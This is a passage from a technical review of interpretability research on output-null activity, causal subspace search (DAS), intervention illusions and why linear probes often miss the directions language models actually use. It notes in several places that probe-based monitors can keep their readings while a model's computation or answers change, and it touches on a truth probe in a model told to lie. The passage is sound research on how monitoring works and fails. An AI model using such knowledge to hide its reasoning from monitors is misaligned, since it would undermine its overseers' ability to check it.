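| Llama-3.1-8B, facts about cities, no passage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the dark parts made Qwen3-8B much less likely to use the passage but hardly affected its memory. The effect in Llama-3.1-8B was in the same direction but weaker. The remembered answer and an unrelated but plausible one became more likely by nearly the same amount, so the shuffling did not specifically favor memory. The models seem to have lost access to the passage without gaining anything to replace it.

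This result need not contradict Cancedda's, although the models differ. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that altering the dark parts left predictions of ordinary text mostly intact. Average error on such text is probably a poor test of whether a model uses its prompt, because predicting most words doesn't require copying a particular fact from earlier in the text.

Kuleshova and colleagues used their finding to build a detector of unfaithful answers. They calculate ‖P₀h‖/‖h‖, the share of a representation's length that lies in the dark space, and treat a low ratio as a sign that the model isn't relying on its source. On long answers to questions, this ratio alone detected unsupported answers with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77 in three models. On short news summaries, the AUC was 0.61 to 0.71 in three other models. Where the researchers tried replacing the dark directions with middling or random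 ones, the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.57.

The detector works less well if the dark space is too small or too large. Eight directions were sometimes too few, and 256 could be too many in a model where they made up a tenth of all dimensions. Kuleshova and colleagues recommend 1.5 to 3 per cent of all dimensions, less than the 5 per cent they used in the shuffling experiments.

A linear probe can't calculate this ratio, because reversing the sign of all the dark activity would leave its length unchanged but reverse its contribution to any linear score. A probe might still predict reliance on the prompt if the dark activity pointed in a consistent direction. But it could miss a change in only the amount of dark activity, even with access to the whole representation.

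We also can't interpret the amount of null-space activity the same way at every layer. In the middle layers it supports use of the prompt, but in the last layer the entropy neurons that Tighidet and colleagues studied write into the same kind of space and slightly suppress copying from the prompt.

### A number held for the next digit

Simple arithmetic gives the clearest demonstration of what lies outside a readout's reach. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so if the answer is 52, it writes 5 and then, in a separate step, 2. The researchers wanted to know whether the model has already worked out the 2 when it writes the 5.

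They gave the model addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as images. They then searched layer 43 of 48, just before the model begins to write, for directions that control the answer. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a causal subspace by swapping its coordinates between inputs, and settled on 22 of 3,840 dimensions. Replacing one problem's coordinates in this subspace with another's made the model write the other problem's full answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the type of problem.

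Juan and colleagues then split the causal subspace according to the digit readout. They took the ten rows of the unembedding matrix for the digits 0 to 9 and subtracted their average, which removes any shift common to all ten logits. The resulting rows sum to zero, so they span only nine dimensions. A singular value decomposition of the overlap between these nine dimensions and the causal subspace produced nine directions that the digit readout uses and 13 that lie in its null space, to within rounding error.

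The numbers 9 and 13 follow from the choice of 22 dimensions and ten digits. Any 22-dimensional subspace contains at least 13 dimensions at right angles to nine given directions. We can't determine from the algebra whether those 13 dimensions contain anything of interest.

Activity in the 13 dimensions identified the number. After aligning these dimensions for one type of problem with those for another, the researchers could match numbers left out of the alignment. The nearest of 20 candidates was correct in 75.5 per cent of cases, compared with 38.3 per cent for random directions in the same null space. But replacing the activity in these 13 dimensions alone produced the other problem's full answer in at most 6.4 per cent of cases.

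To find out what the 13 hidden dimensions do, Juan and colleagues combined activity from two problems whose answers shared a first digit, such as 52 and 57. They took the nine readout directions from the problem with answer 52 and the 13 hidden ones from the problem with answer 57. The model gave the shared first digit a probability of 0.965, almost the same as the 0.963 it gave when all 22 directions came from one problem. But it wrote 57 in 69.2 per cent of cases and 52 in 3.7 per cent.

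In a second experiment, the researchers edited the activity once, supplied the shared first digit themselves, and observed which digit the model predicted next. The table uses 52 and 57 to stand for all the pairs.

| Source of the nine readout directions | Source of the 13 hidden directions | Probability that the next digit is 2 | Probability that it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 0.824 | 0.010 |
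| 52 | 57 | 0.040 | 0.737 |
| 52 | Left as they were | 0.132 | 0.087 |

When the hidden directions came from the second problem, the model's most likely next digit matched that problem's digit 77.6 per cent of the time. A probe confined to the nine readout directions would score the same in the first two rows, even though the model goes on to write different numbers.

The hidden activity reaches the next step through attention. While processing the first digit, the model can attend to the last token of the prompt, where the researchers had made their edit. At layer 44, the edit had hardly moved the new token's activity in the direction that would favour 7 over 2. At layer 45, once attention could bring in the edited information, most of the movement was in that direction. The model had converted the hidden activity into a form that the digit readout could use.

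Activity is therefore output-null only for a particular output at a particular moment. The 13 directions are almost null for the first digit but potent for the second, much as preparatory activity in motor cortex produces no force during the wait but shapes the reach that follows. When two answers had different first digits, replacing only the hidden activity still produced the new first digit in 14.0 per cent of cases, compared with 94.7 per cent when activity in the readout directions was replaced. The layers after the 43rd can convert some of the hidden activity into a form that affects the output before the model writes anything.

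Juan and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, where a causal subspace of 32 dimensions split into 9 and 23. They had less control over that model's answers, since replacing all 32 coordinates produced the intended number in only 30 to 40 per cent of cases. In Gemma, they found similar hidden activity when the model only had to repeat a number, so this activity seems to represent the number the model is about to write, whether or not the model had to calculate it.

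The causal directions also depended on whether the model received a problem as text or as an image. Directions learned from either format recovered only part of the effect in the other, averaging 53.2 per cent of what directions learned on the target format achieved for the same operation. A single rotation and change of scale raised this to 91.4 per cent. A probe fitted to written problems could therefore read partly the wrong directions when the same problems are given as images, even though the model's weights have not changed.

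In a standard language model, only the final normalisation and the readout use the activity that leaves the last layer. Attention at later tokens draws on the activity entering each layer, not on the last layer's output, so whatever the normalisation and readout discard can't affect a later token. At layer 43, or any earlier layer, activity outside the readout's reach may still determine what the model outputs next.

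## How is the split made in earlier layers, and how far can it be trusted?

At the last layer, researchers can use the readout matrix to find the changes that don't affect the output. In earlier layers, they have to estimate which changes will have no effect after passing through the rest of the network. They can use derivatives, swap parts of representations between inputs, or train a transformation to separate the parts that affect the output from those that don't. Each method can misclassify activity that matters as activity that doesn't, and some also make the reverse error.

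### Why no single matrix is enough

As in the ReLU example, which changes leave a nonlinear function's output the same can depend on the input. Suppose the later layers multiply two coordinates, so that the output is h₁h₂. Changing h₁ has no effect at (1, 0), where h₂ is zero, and changing h₂ has no effect at (0, 1), where h₁ is zero. Each coordinate does affect the output at the other point. Real language models contain such products, since attention multiplies one token's activity by another's.

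One could instead collect all the matrices that later layers apply to a representation and look for directions that they all map to zero. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked this in GPT-2 Small after layer 8 and found no such direction, even when they considered only the query matrices of later attention heads, which determine what each head looks for. They therefore used just three heads known to matter for their task, whose query matrices together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. This gave them a null space that holds only for those heads.

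### Derivatives at one input

The Jacobian is the best linear description of the later layers near a single input. It is the matrix J(x) = ∂o/∂h, with one row for each output logit and one column for each coordinate of the representation h. A small step αv changes the logits by about αJ(x)v. Researchers can decompose J(x) as they would the readout matrix and treat directions with small singular values as a local effective null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, define the effective rank as

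rank_ε(J) = the number of singular values σᵢ larger than ε·σ_max,

with ε set to 0.01, for example. The remaining directions count as null.

This assumes that the change is small and the input stays the same. For example, if the output is h₁h₂, its Jacobian is (h₂, h₁), which is zero at (0, 0). Every direction appears irrelevant there, but moving to (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Gradients pooled over many inputs

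Pooling derivatives from many inputs reduces the dependence on any one of them. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, did this for latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps as vectors instead of writing them as text. For each input i and step t, they computed the gradient of the model's loss (its prediction error) with respect to the vector h at that step. They stacked the gradients as rows of a matrix G_t and kept the leading right singular vectors that captured 95 per cent of its energy, or total squared size. With these vectors as the columns of B_t, a representation splits into

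h = B_tB_tᵀh + (I − B_tB_tᵀ)h,

where the loss should be sensitive to the first term and much less so to the second.

The cut-off can discard directions that matter a lot for only a few inputs. If 96 of 100 gradients point along one axis and four equally long ones point along another, the first axis has 96 per cent of the energy. The method then treats the second axis as irrelevant, though it may control the answer for four inputs. The method can also miss influential directions because the gradient of the usual loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the right answer, so those inputs contribute little to the subspace.

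Aswal and colleagues tested the subspace in small models by multiplying the first term by factors from 0 to 100. On a task that required following links in a graph, setting the term to zero left accuracy intact, but large factors changed the answers of two of the four models significantly more often than the same factors did in a random subspace of equal size. So activity that a model doesn't need for the task may still be able to change its answer. However, multiplying the term by 100 may produce states that never occur naturally, so the test doesn't show that the later layers normally use this activity.

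Another of the four models did use its reasoning vectors on this task, since removing them reduced its accuracy from 96.0 to 91.8 per cent. The gradient subspace did not capture that influence.

### Low variance is not low effect

A direction in which a network's activity hardly varies across inputs can still affect the output, because variance measures how much the inputs move the representation in that direction, not how later layers respond when it moves. Recording activity on many inputs therefore can't replace derivatives for identifying irrelevant directions.

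A toy network from Makelov and colleagues turns an input x into the representation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Splitting these coordinates by variance would misclassify the first two, because h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ is always 0 even though adding 1 to it would raise the output by 2.

Venkatesh and Kurapath make this mistake when they estimate the size of a null space. They studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its text, for example to make it more formal. They argue that if Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect for small steps, so behaviour alone can't identify v. This is correct wherever J has a null space. But they estimated the size of that space from the covariance of activity across 200 prompts. They counted singular values above 0.01 and reported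 null-space fractions of about 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen2.5-3B.

The covariance contains no information about the output. With one vector per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as null regardless of how the model uses them. The reported fractions also match 1 − rank/1000 rather than the stated formula, (d − rank)/d, which gives about 0.985 for Llama and 0.93 to 0.94 for Qwen.

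Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements show that these directions affect the logits. They added a random vector of the same length as the steering vector and at right angles to it. Over 90 per cent of such a vector's squared length should lie in the supposed null space, so it should have had little effect. But it moved the logits 54 to 105 per cent as far as the steering vector did.

They emphasise a different comparison, in which this movement was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the logits under the steering vector and those under a random vector. But replacing one vector with another both removes the old vector and adds the new one. If these two changes are equally large and independent, their combined effect is √2 times either alone, so the ratio is 0.71 even when no direction is special. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, as expected given that its steering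 vectors moved the logits further than the random ones did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's results still show that adding random vectors of length 1 hardly affected traits such as formality and politeness, as measured by classifiers. The classifiers' scores for the model's text differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. That finding is much weaker than a finding that the vectors had no effect on the output. They acknowledge that they didn't compare their estimated null space with the Jacobian's.

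### Swapping parts of representations

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the digit experiments in Gemma, tests effects directly. Researchers first write a simple program as a hypothesis about how the network solves a task. For example, a network that adds three numbers might first compute S, the sum of the first two. The researchers run the network on a target input, 1 + 2 + 4, and a source input, 5 + 3 + 1. If they could replace only S in the target run with its value from the source run, 8, the answer should change from 7 to 8 + 4 = 12.

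DAS searches for directions that make this happen. In the notation of Grant and colleagues, with a linear transformation A, the new representation is

ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D)A h_target + D A h_source],

where D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the k coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. In the standard version, described in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), A is a rotation. For a single direction d of length 1, the equation becomes ĥ = h_target + [d·(h_source − h_target)]d. If the target is (1, 4), the source is (3, 0) and d is (1, 0), the result is (3, 4).

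Training adjusts A to maximise the probability of the predicted answer and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Researchers then test the trained A on new pairs, and the share for which the network gives the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace, k, along with the rotation, so researchers don't have to choose it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the method selected 2,137 dimensions, 52.2 per cent of the total, for the carry in a column of an addition problem, although a single yes-or-no variable could fit in one dimension. We therefore shouldn't read the other 47.8 per cent as a measurement of how much activity is irrelevant.

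Grant and colleagues give every variable in the program its own subspace and describe the remaining coordinates as functionally irrelevant. That description is safe only if the program is complete. If the program for the addition task left out the third number, that number would end up in the remaining coordinates, although the network needs it. Those coordinates could also contain a second copy of S that the network uses on other inputs. Researchers would have to swap them too and see whether anything changed to find out whether they are inert.

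Whether IIA is high also depends on which swaps are tested. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually estimate IIA from randomly sampled inputs because testing every input is impractical. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise treats a DAS result as relative to a specified family of interventions.

### Effects through a dormant direction

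DAS can also make the opposite error and find a direction that changes the output in the predicted way but doesn't play that role in the network's normal operation. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens in the toy network with the representation (x, 0, x). The first coordinate is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines them.

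Swapping along this direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts. But the third coordinate, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The swap used the difference in the disconnected coordinate to activate the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops just before the name of the person John gives something to, the model correctly predicts "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names among the 3,072 hidden neurons of layer 8's feed-forward block. Earlier research had found that this block contributes little to the task. Its hidden neurons affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions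 are exactly null. For comparison, they learned a direction in the full representation after layer 8, where the three heads' query matrices defined the null space.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. At 100 per cent, the average preference disappears, and at higher values it reverses.

| Part swapped | Feed-forward neurons in layer 8 | Representation after layer 8 |
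|---|---|---|
| All activity | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Null-space part of that direction | 0% | 13.9% |

In the feed-forward block, the learned direction depended heavily on a component that the output matrix maps to zero, and swapping all the neurons had no comparable effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that a successful swap doesn't show that training put the variable there. The direction in the full representation passed the same tests, so they don't reject DAS altogether.

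Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activity produced by earlier layers will usually have some component in the null space of later ones, so a faithful direction may have one too. They also point out that the feed-forward direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the logit difference a better measure, because several components contribute to the model's choice in this task, and three effects of that size together would change the answer.

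Wu and colleagues also applied the row-space test to the toy network's third coordinate, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, and calculated that its row-space part keeps only 20 per cent of the direction's effect. This figure depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. If we swap along the whole line it spans, as Makelov and colleagues describe, it keeps the full effect. The toy network's row space has only one dimension, so the row-space part of the illusory direction spans the same line and also keeps the full effect. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would exchange the directions' roles.

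*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target representations and w the gradient of the output. For small changes, swapping the whole representation moves the output by w·Δ, and swapping only along a unit direction d moves it by (w·d)(d·Δ). Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, the effects of these single-direction swaps add up to w·Δ. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

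For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping everything moves the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and w moves it by 1.207, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction moves it by −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping everything leaves the output unchanged, but swapping only along the halfway direction still moves it by 0.5. In this second case, the halfway direction combines a disconnected and a dormant direction, as Makelov and colleagues described.

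Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with swapping the whole state at 18,221 sites in six small language models. With its usual loss, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS moved the output even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input. The usual loss keeps rewarding larger effects, and when they trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

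They recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned one. That comparison would have raised suspicion about the feed-forward direction, whose effect was 46.7 per cent against −8 per cent for the whole state. But it can't show whether a direction is the one the network uses, because in the toy network the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state.

### Learned blocks and what remains

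Other researchers train a transformation to separate functions they have chosen in advance. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for a matrix Q such that

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res],

where z_A should support function A, z_B should support function B, and the residual block z_res holds everything else. Q may only reorder neurons, or it may be a rotation, or it may be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others. Because Q is invertible, the transformation itself loses no information.

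In recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with linear readouts so that z_A was sufficient for one task and z_B for another. They then set one block to zero at every time step, converted the result back with Q⁻¹, and measured performance on both tasks. Their index is higher when removing each block harms its own task and spares the other. In networks with tanh neurons, the index was 0 when the blocks were made up of individual neurons, 0.37 when Q was a rotation, and 0.47 when Q was a general invertible matrix.

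At most, the residual block is irrelevant to the two chosen tasks, since it has to hold whatever else the other nine need. It may also contain information about A, because training requires z_A to be sufficient but doesn't require z_res to exclude that information. In pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues checked whether nearby points in a block shared a property such as an image's content or a sentence's meaning. This check shows how the representation is organised, but not whether the network's output depends on the block.

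### When interventions create unnatural states

Swapping, deleting and amplifying activity can all produce representations that the network would never produce by itself. Grant and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable when researchers swap individual coordinates. Suppose natural representations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the origin. With enough swaps, the same happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

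They also measured this divergence in language models using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set would have to move to form the other. They tested three common ways of altering representations: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered representations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural representations were from each other.

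Such divergence may be harmless. If it lies in the null space of the next matrix, it cannot change anything that depends only on that matrix's output. Grant and colleagues extend the argument to variables that affect later layers only through their sign. Changing such a variable from 3 to 0.2 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on what the researchers want to claim. For example, if a neuron that excites a muscle and one that inhibits it become more active by equal amounts, the muscle's total input stays the same but each neuron's contribution changes. This is harmless to a claim about the total input but not to one about the individual connections.

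Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how divergence can mislead. Its three ReLU units process a representation with four coordinates, and a positive sum of their outputs means class A. Each class contains two natural representations. The researchers add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to both class B representations.

| Representation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
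|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered representations count as class A, so the experiment appears to succeed. But in case 1, the whole effect comes through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural representation. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. In case 2, the effect comes through unit 1, as it does for some natural members of class A.

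The activity in unit 3 can also cause errors later. Grant and colleagues' three-class network extends this one. In that network, an edit seemed harmless until a number supplied by the context passed 0.75. Unit 3 contributes to the score for class C, so its unnatural activity brings the network closer to predicting C, without changing the prediction in most contexts.

To reduce the divergence, they add a second loss to DAS. For each swap, they average natural representations that have the variable values the swap should produce. They call this average h_CL and penalise the altered representation's distance from it:

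L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The total loss is εL_CL + L_DAS, where ε sets the strength of the penalty. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues applied the penalty only to the causal subspaces and used it as the only loss. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was 0.999, compared with 0.997 for ordinary DAS. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training, though this has been shown only in simple synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence or rule out remaining hidden pathways.

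The average of natural representations can also be unnatural. In the three-unit network, the average of the two class A representations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three units. A penalty that pulled altered representations towards this average would pull them towards a point that the network doesn't classify as class A.

### Irrelevant to which inputs, at which layer, and for how long

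Activity is irrelevant only for a given set of inputs, at a given layer and over a given period, although some null spaces hold for every input. The feed-forward neurons of GPT-2's layer 8 have at least 2,304 exactly null dimensions for any text, because only the block's output matrix takes them as input. The same isn't true of the representation that enters the block. A change there might alter the neurons only in null directions and still reach later layers, because the model also passes the representation directly around the block.

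The period matters because a network may use different directions at different steps. Aswal and colleagues measured the overlap between the gradient subspaces of successive reasoning steps on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). In most of their models, the subspaces stayed almost the same on the graph task. In one model doing arithmetic, they rotated substantially from step to step, so directions that hardly affected the loss at one step could matter at the next. Similarly, Gemma holds digits for its next token, and a test that stopped at the first digit would have classified most of that activity as irrelevant.

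## Do trained probes follow the directions that a network uses?

In principle, a linear probe can copy the network's readout, be at right angles to every direction the network uses, or fall anywhere in between. A probe that copies the readout misses every null-space change, while one at right angles responds to changes that don't affect the output and misses changes that do. In experiments published in 2026, trained probes fell at several points between these extremes, partly because the researchers used different labels, penalties and tests.

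### A probe for dates

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked language models questions such as how many days lie between 15 March and 22 June. They trained a linear probe on the activity of Gemma 2 2B to predict the day of the year, represented as a point on a circle. The probe, a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on squared weights), predicted the day almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 at the layer they studied and 0.996 at its best.

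The model answered 42 per cent of the questions correctly. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from its activity, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, no more than removing random directions could cause. Removing a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer, found with a variant of DAS, reduced accuracy to zero. Removing similar subspaces reduced accuracy from 44 per cent to zero in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51 to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51 to 6 in Gemma 2 9B.

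Fadnavis and colleagues measured the principal angles between the probe's subspace and the damaging one. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The average, which they call the readout–mediator angle, is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 2B it was 88.3° for two-dimensional subspaces and 87.9° for four-dimensional ones. They calculate 88.3° and 87.6° for random subspaces of these sizes in the model's 2,304 dimensions, so the probe was no closer to the damaging subspace than chance. Of the other models, they report the angle only for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where it was 86.9°. In Gemma 2 2B they also found angles of about 88° for single-digit addition and for movement along a number line.

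Such a probe could keep reading the dates correctly while missing an update that alters how the model works out durations. If the probe's weight vector has length 1 and a random orientation, the part that lies in a given four-dimensional subspace has a length of about √(4/2304), or 0.04. A change of length 10 within that subspace would then move the score by at most about 0.4, compared with 10 for an equal change along the probe's own direction.

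It is less clear that the model works out durations in the damaging subspace. Standard DAS swaps activity between inputs, but Fadnavis and colleagues searched for directions whose removal made the right answer as unlikely as possible. A model that had only lost the dates could still guess evenly among 365 durations, which would give an error of 5.9 nats. Removing the four directions raised the error by 69 nats, and the model's answers no longer began with a number. The removal evidently did more than delete the dates, but it didn't break the model in general, since the model still answered all 80 addition and all 80 counting questions correctly.

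The angle also poorly predicted the effect of removing directions. The four directions in which activity varied most were at 86.7° to the damaging subspace, nearly as far from it as the probe was, but removing them lowered performance by 18.5 points. An angle doesn't measure how much activity lies along each direction. On average, removing the damaging subspace took out 19 per cent of a representation's length, compared with 4 per cent for a random four-dimensional subspace and 3 per cent for the probe's. Removing the probe's directions changed the representation so little that we shouldn't expect it to have changed many answers.

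### What removing a direction can show

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a similar mismatch in a very different network. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one slowly and one quickly. Linear probes identified whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule with about 88 per cent accuracy, and whether the model's path through a maze was valid with 96 per cent accuracy. Removing the probes' directions had small effects, comparable to those of removing random directions, whereas removing the whole slow state at every step lowered Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 points.

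The maze experiments also showed that a probe's accuracy doesn't reveal which state the network relies on. Probes identified valid paths with 95.7 per cent accuracy from the slow state and 92.1 per cent from the fast one. But when Rodrigues and Kang replaced the fast state with one from another maze, from the fifth of 16 steps onward, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 per cent. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the final step.

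A sparse autoencoder did not locate the important directions either. Removing its 50 most active latents lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random ones. The researchers conclude that the computation is spread widely across the network's activity. If so, removing any single direction would do little, whether or not the network used it.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) objects more generally that removing the direction a probe uses does not show whether the network needs a variable if another copy of that variable remains. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and a probe uses the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a refitted one can read y from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy will collapse if its later layers use the first coordinate and stay the same if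 they use the second, although y is still there in both cases.

This happened in every network that Jiang checked. One of them tracked parity, which is whether its input so far contained an odd or even number of ones. Its probe was 98.7 per cent accurate, and after Jiang removed the probe's direction, a refitted probe was 98.8 per cent accurate.

Jiang then removed the probe's direction, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated these steps until no linear probe did better than guessing or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. Small networks trained on parity and on a task that required combining permutations had lost at most 4.9 per cent of their accuracy above chance when one direction was removed. When the whole set was removed, they lost between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of network and task, compared with at most 4 per cent when random subspaces of the same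 size were removed.

The one exception was a run of a parity network that still solved the task after the removal of 23 directions left a refitted probe at 51 per cent. The network may have kept the parity in a nonlinear form, which this method can't remove. In larger pretrained models, Jiang usually ran out of directions to remove before the probes fell to chance, so those results understate how much complete removal would reduce the networks' performance.

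Jiang's argument weakens the claim that a model doesn't need the information a probe reads, but it doesn't show that the probe reads the copy of that information that the model uses. If the representation is (y, y), the later layers might use the second coordinate while the probe uses the first. An update could then corrupt the second coordinate and change the output without changing the probe's score, even though the network depends on y.

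Jiang also recommends measuring how much activity lies along a probe's direction, and disregards the removal of a single direction if it carries less than three times as much activity as a random one. By that standard, we can conclude little from the 0.6-point drop for the date probe, because its directions carried less activity than random ones. Fadnavis and colleagues also removed four dimensions chosen by two methods designed to erase a concept, and accuracy still didn't fall. But Jiang usually had to remove far more than four dimensions, even in much narrower networks. We would need to refit the probe after the removal to know whether four were enough to erase the dates.

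### What a penalty on the weights repairs

A probe can end up in directions with very little activity because of how researchers fit it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse linear regression along the principal components of a network's activity, where each component's weight can be worked out separately:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n).

Here cov is the component's covariance with the target in the data, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty strength. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0.

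A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ/√n for n examples, where σ is the component's standard deviation and the target's is 1. Without a penalty, the component's weight is this covariance divided by its variance, σ², or about 1/(σ√n), which grows as σ shrinks. With 8,000 examples, the weight of an irrelevant component is about 0.011 if its standard deviation is 1, but 1.1 if its standard deviation is 0.01. Setting the penalty λ to 80 adds λ/n, or 0.01, to the variance in the denominator, which lowers the second weight to 0.011 and barely affects the first.

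Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks. The first was a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate the correct probability of each state at every step. They pushed the transformer's activity towards chosen values of these probabilities. The second was Llama-2-7B, which they prompted with the start of a sentence giving a person's year of birth. They copied the activity along a probe's direction from the run for one person into the run for another, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. For comparison, they used DAS to find directions that made these interventions work.

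| Network and direction | Error in reading the target | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |

The probes without a penalty predicted their targets most accurately, but intervening with them had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while DAS reduced it to 6.4. In the small transformer, 91.5 per cent of the unpenalised probe's squared weight was on a single component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸, which is probably little more than rounding error.

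Testing a probe on held-out examples doesn't reliably show whether it follows a direction the network uses. In Llama, the unpenalised probe's error rose to 0.38 on new people, compared with 0.28 for the penalised probe, so this test would have favoured the better direction. But in the small transformer, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times more accurate on new sequences. The researchers chose each penalty by how well the interventions worked, because a penalty chosen for accuracy could be too weak. Too strong a penalty also made Llama's interventions worse.

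These results suggest another reading of the date experiment, which is that a stronger penalty might have brought the probe closer to directions that affect the answer. Fadnavis and colleagues used a penalty, but their probe still lay in directions with unusually little activity, as the unpenalised probes did in Emneby and colleagues' experiments. This is only a possibility, because Emneby and colleagues tested one language model and one property of it, and their theory covers regression rather than the logistic probes that most monitors use.

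### Which parts of a probe affect the answer

A probe's direction can influence a network's output even when most of what that direction resembles does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and studied an existing probe for truth in the model. Removing the probe's direction from layer 20 changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the model depended on it to some extent.

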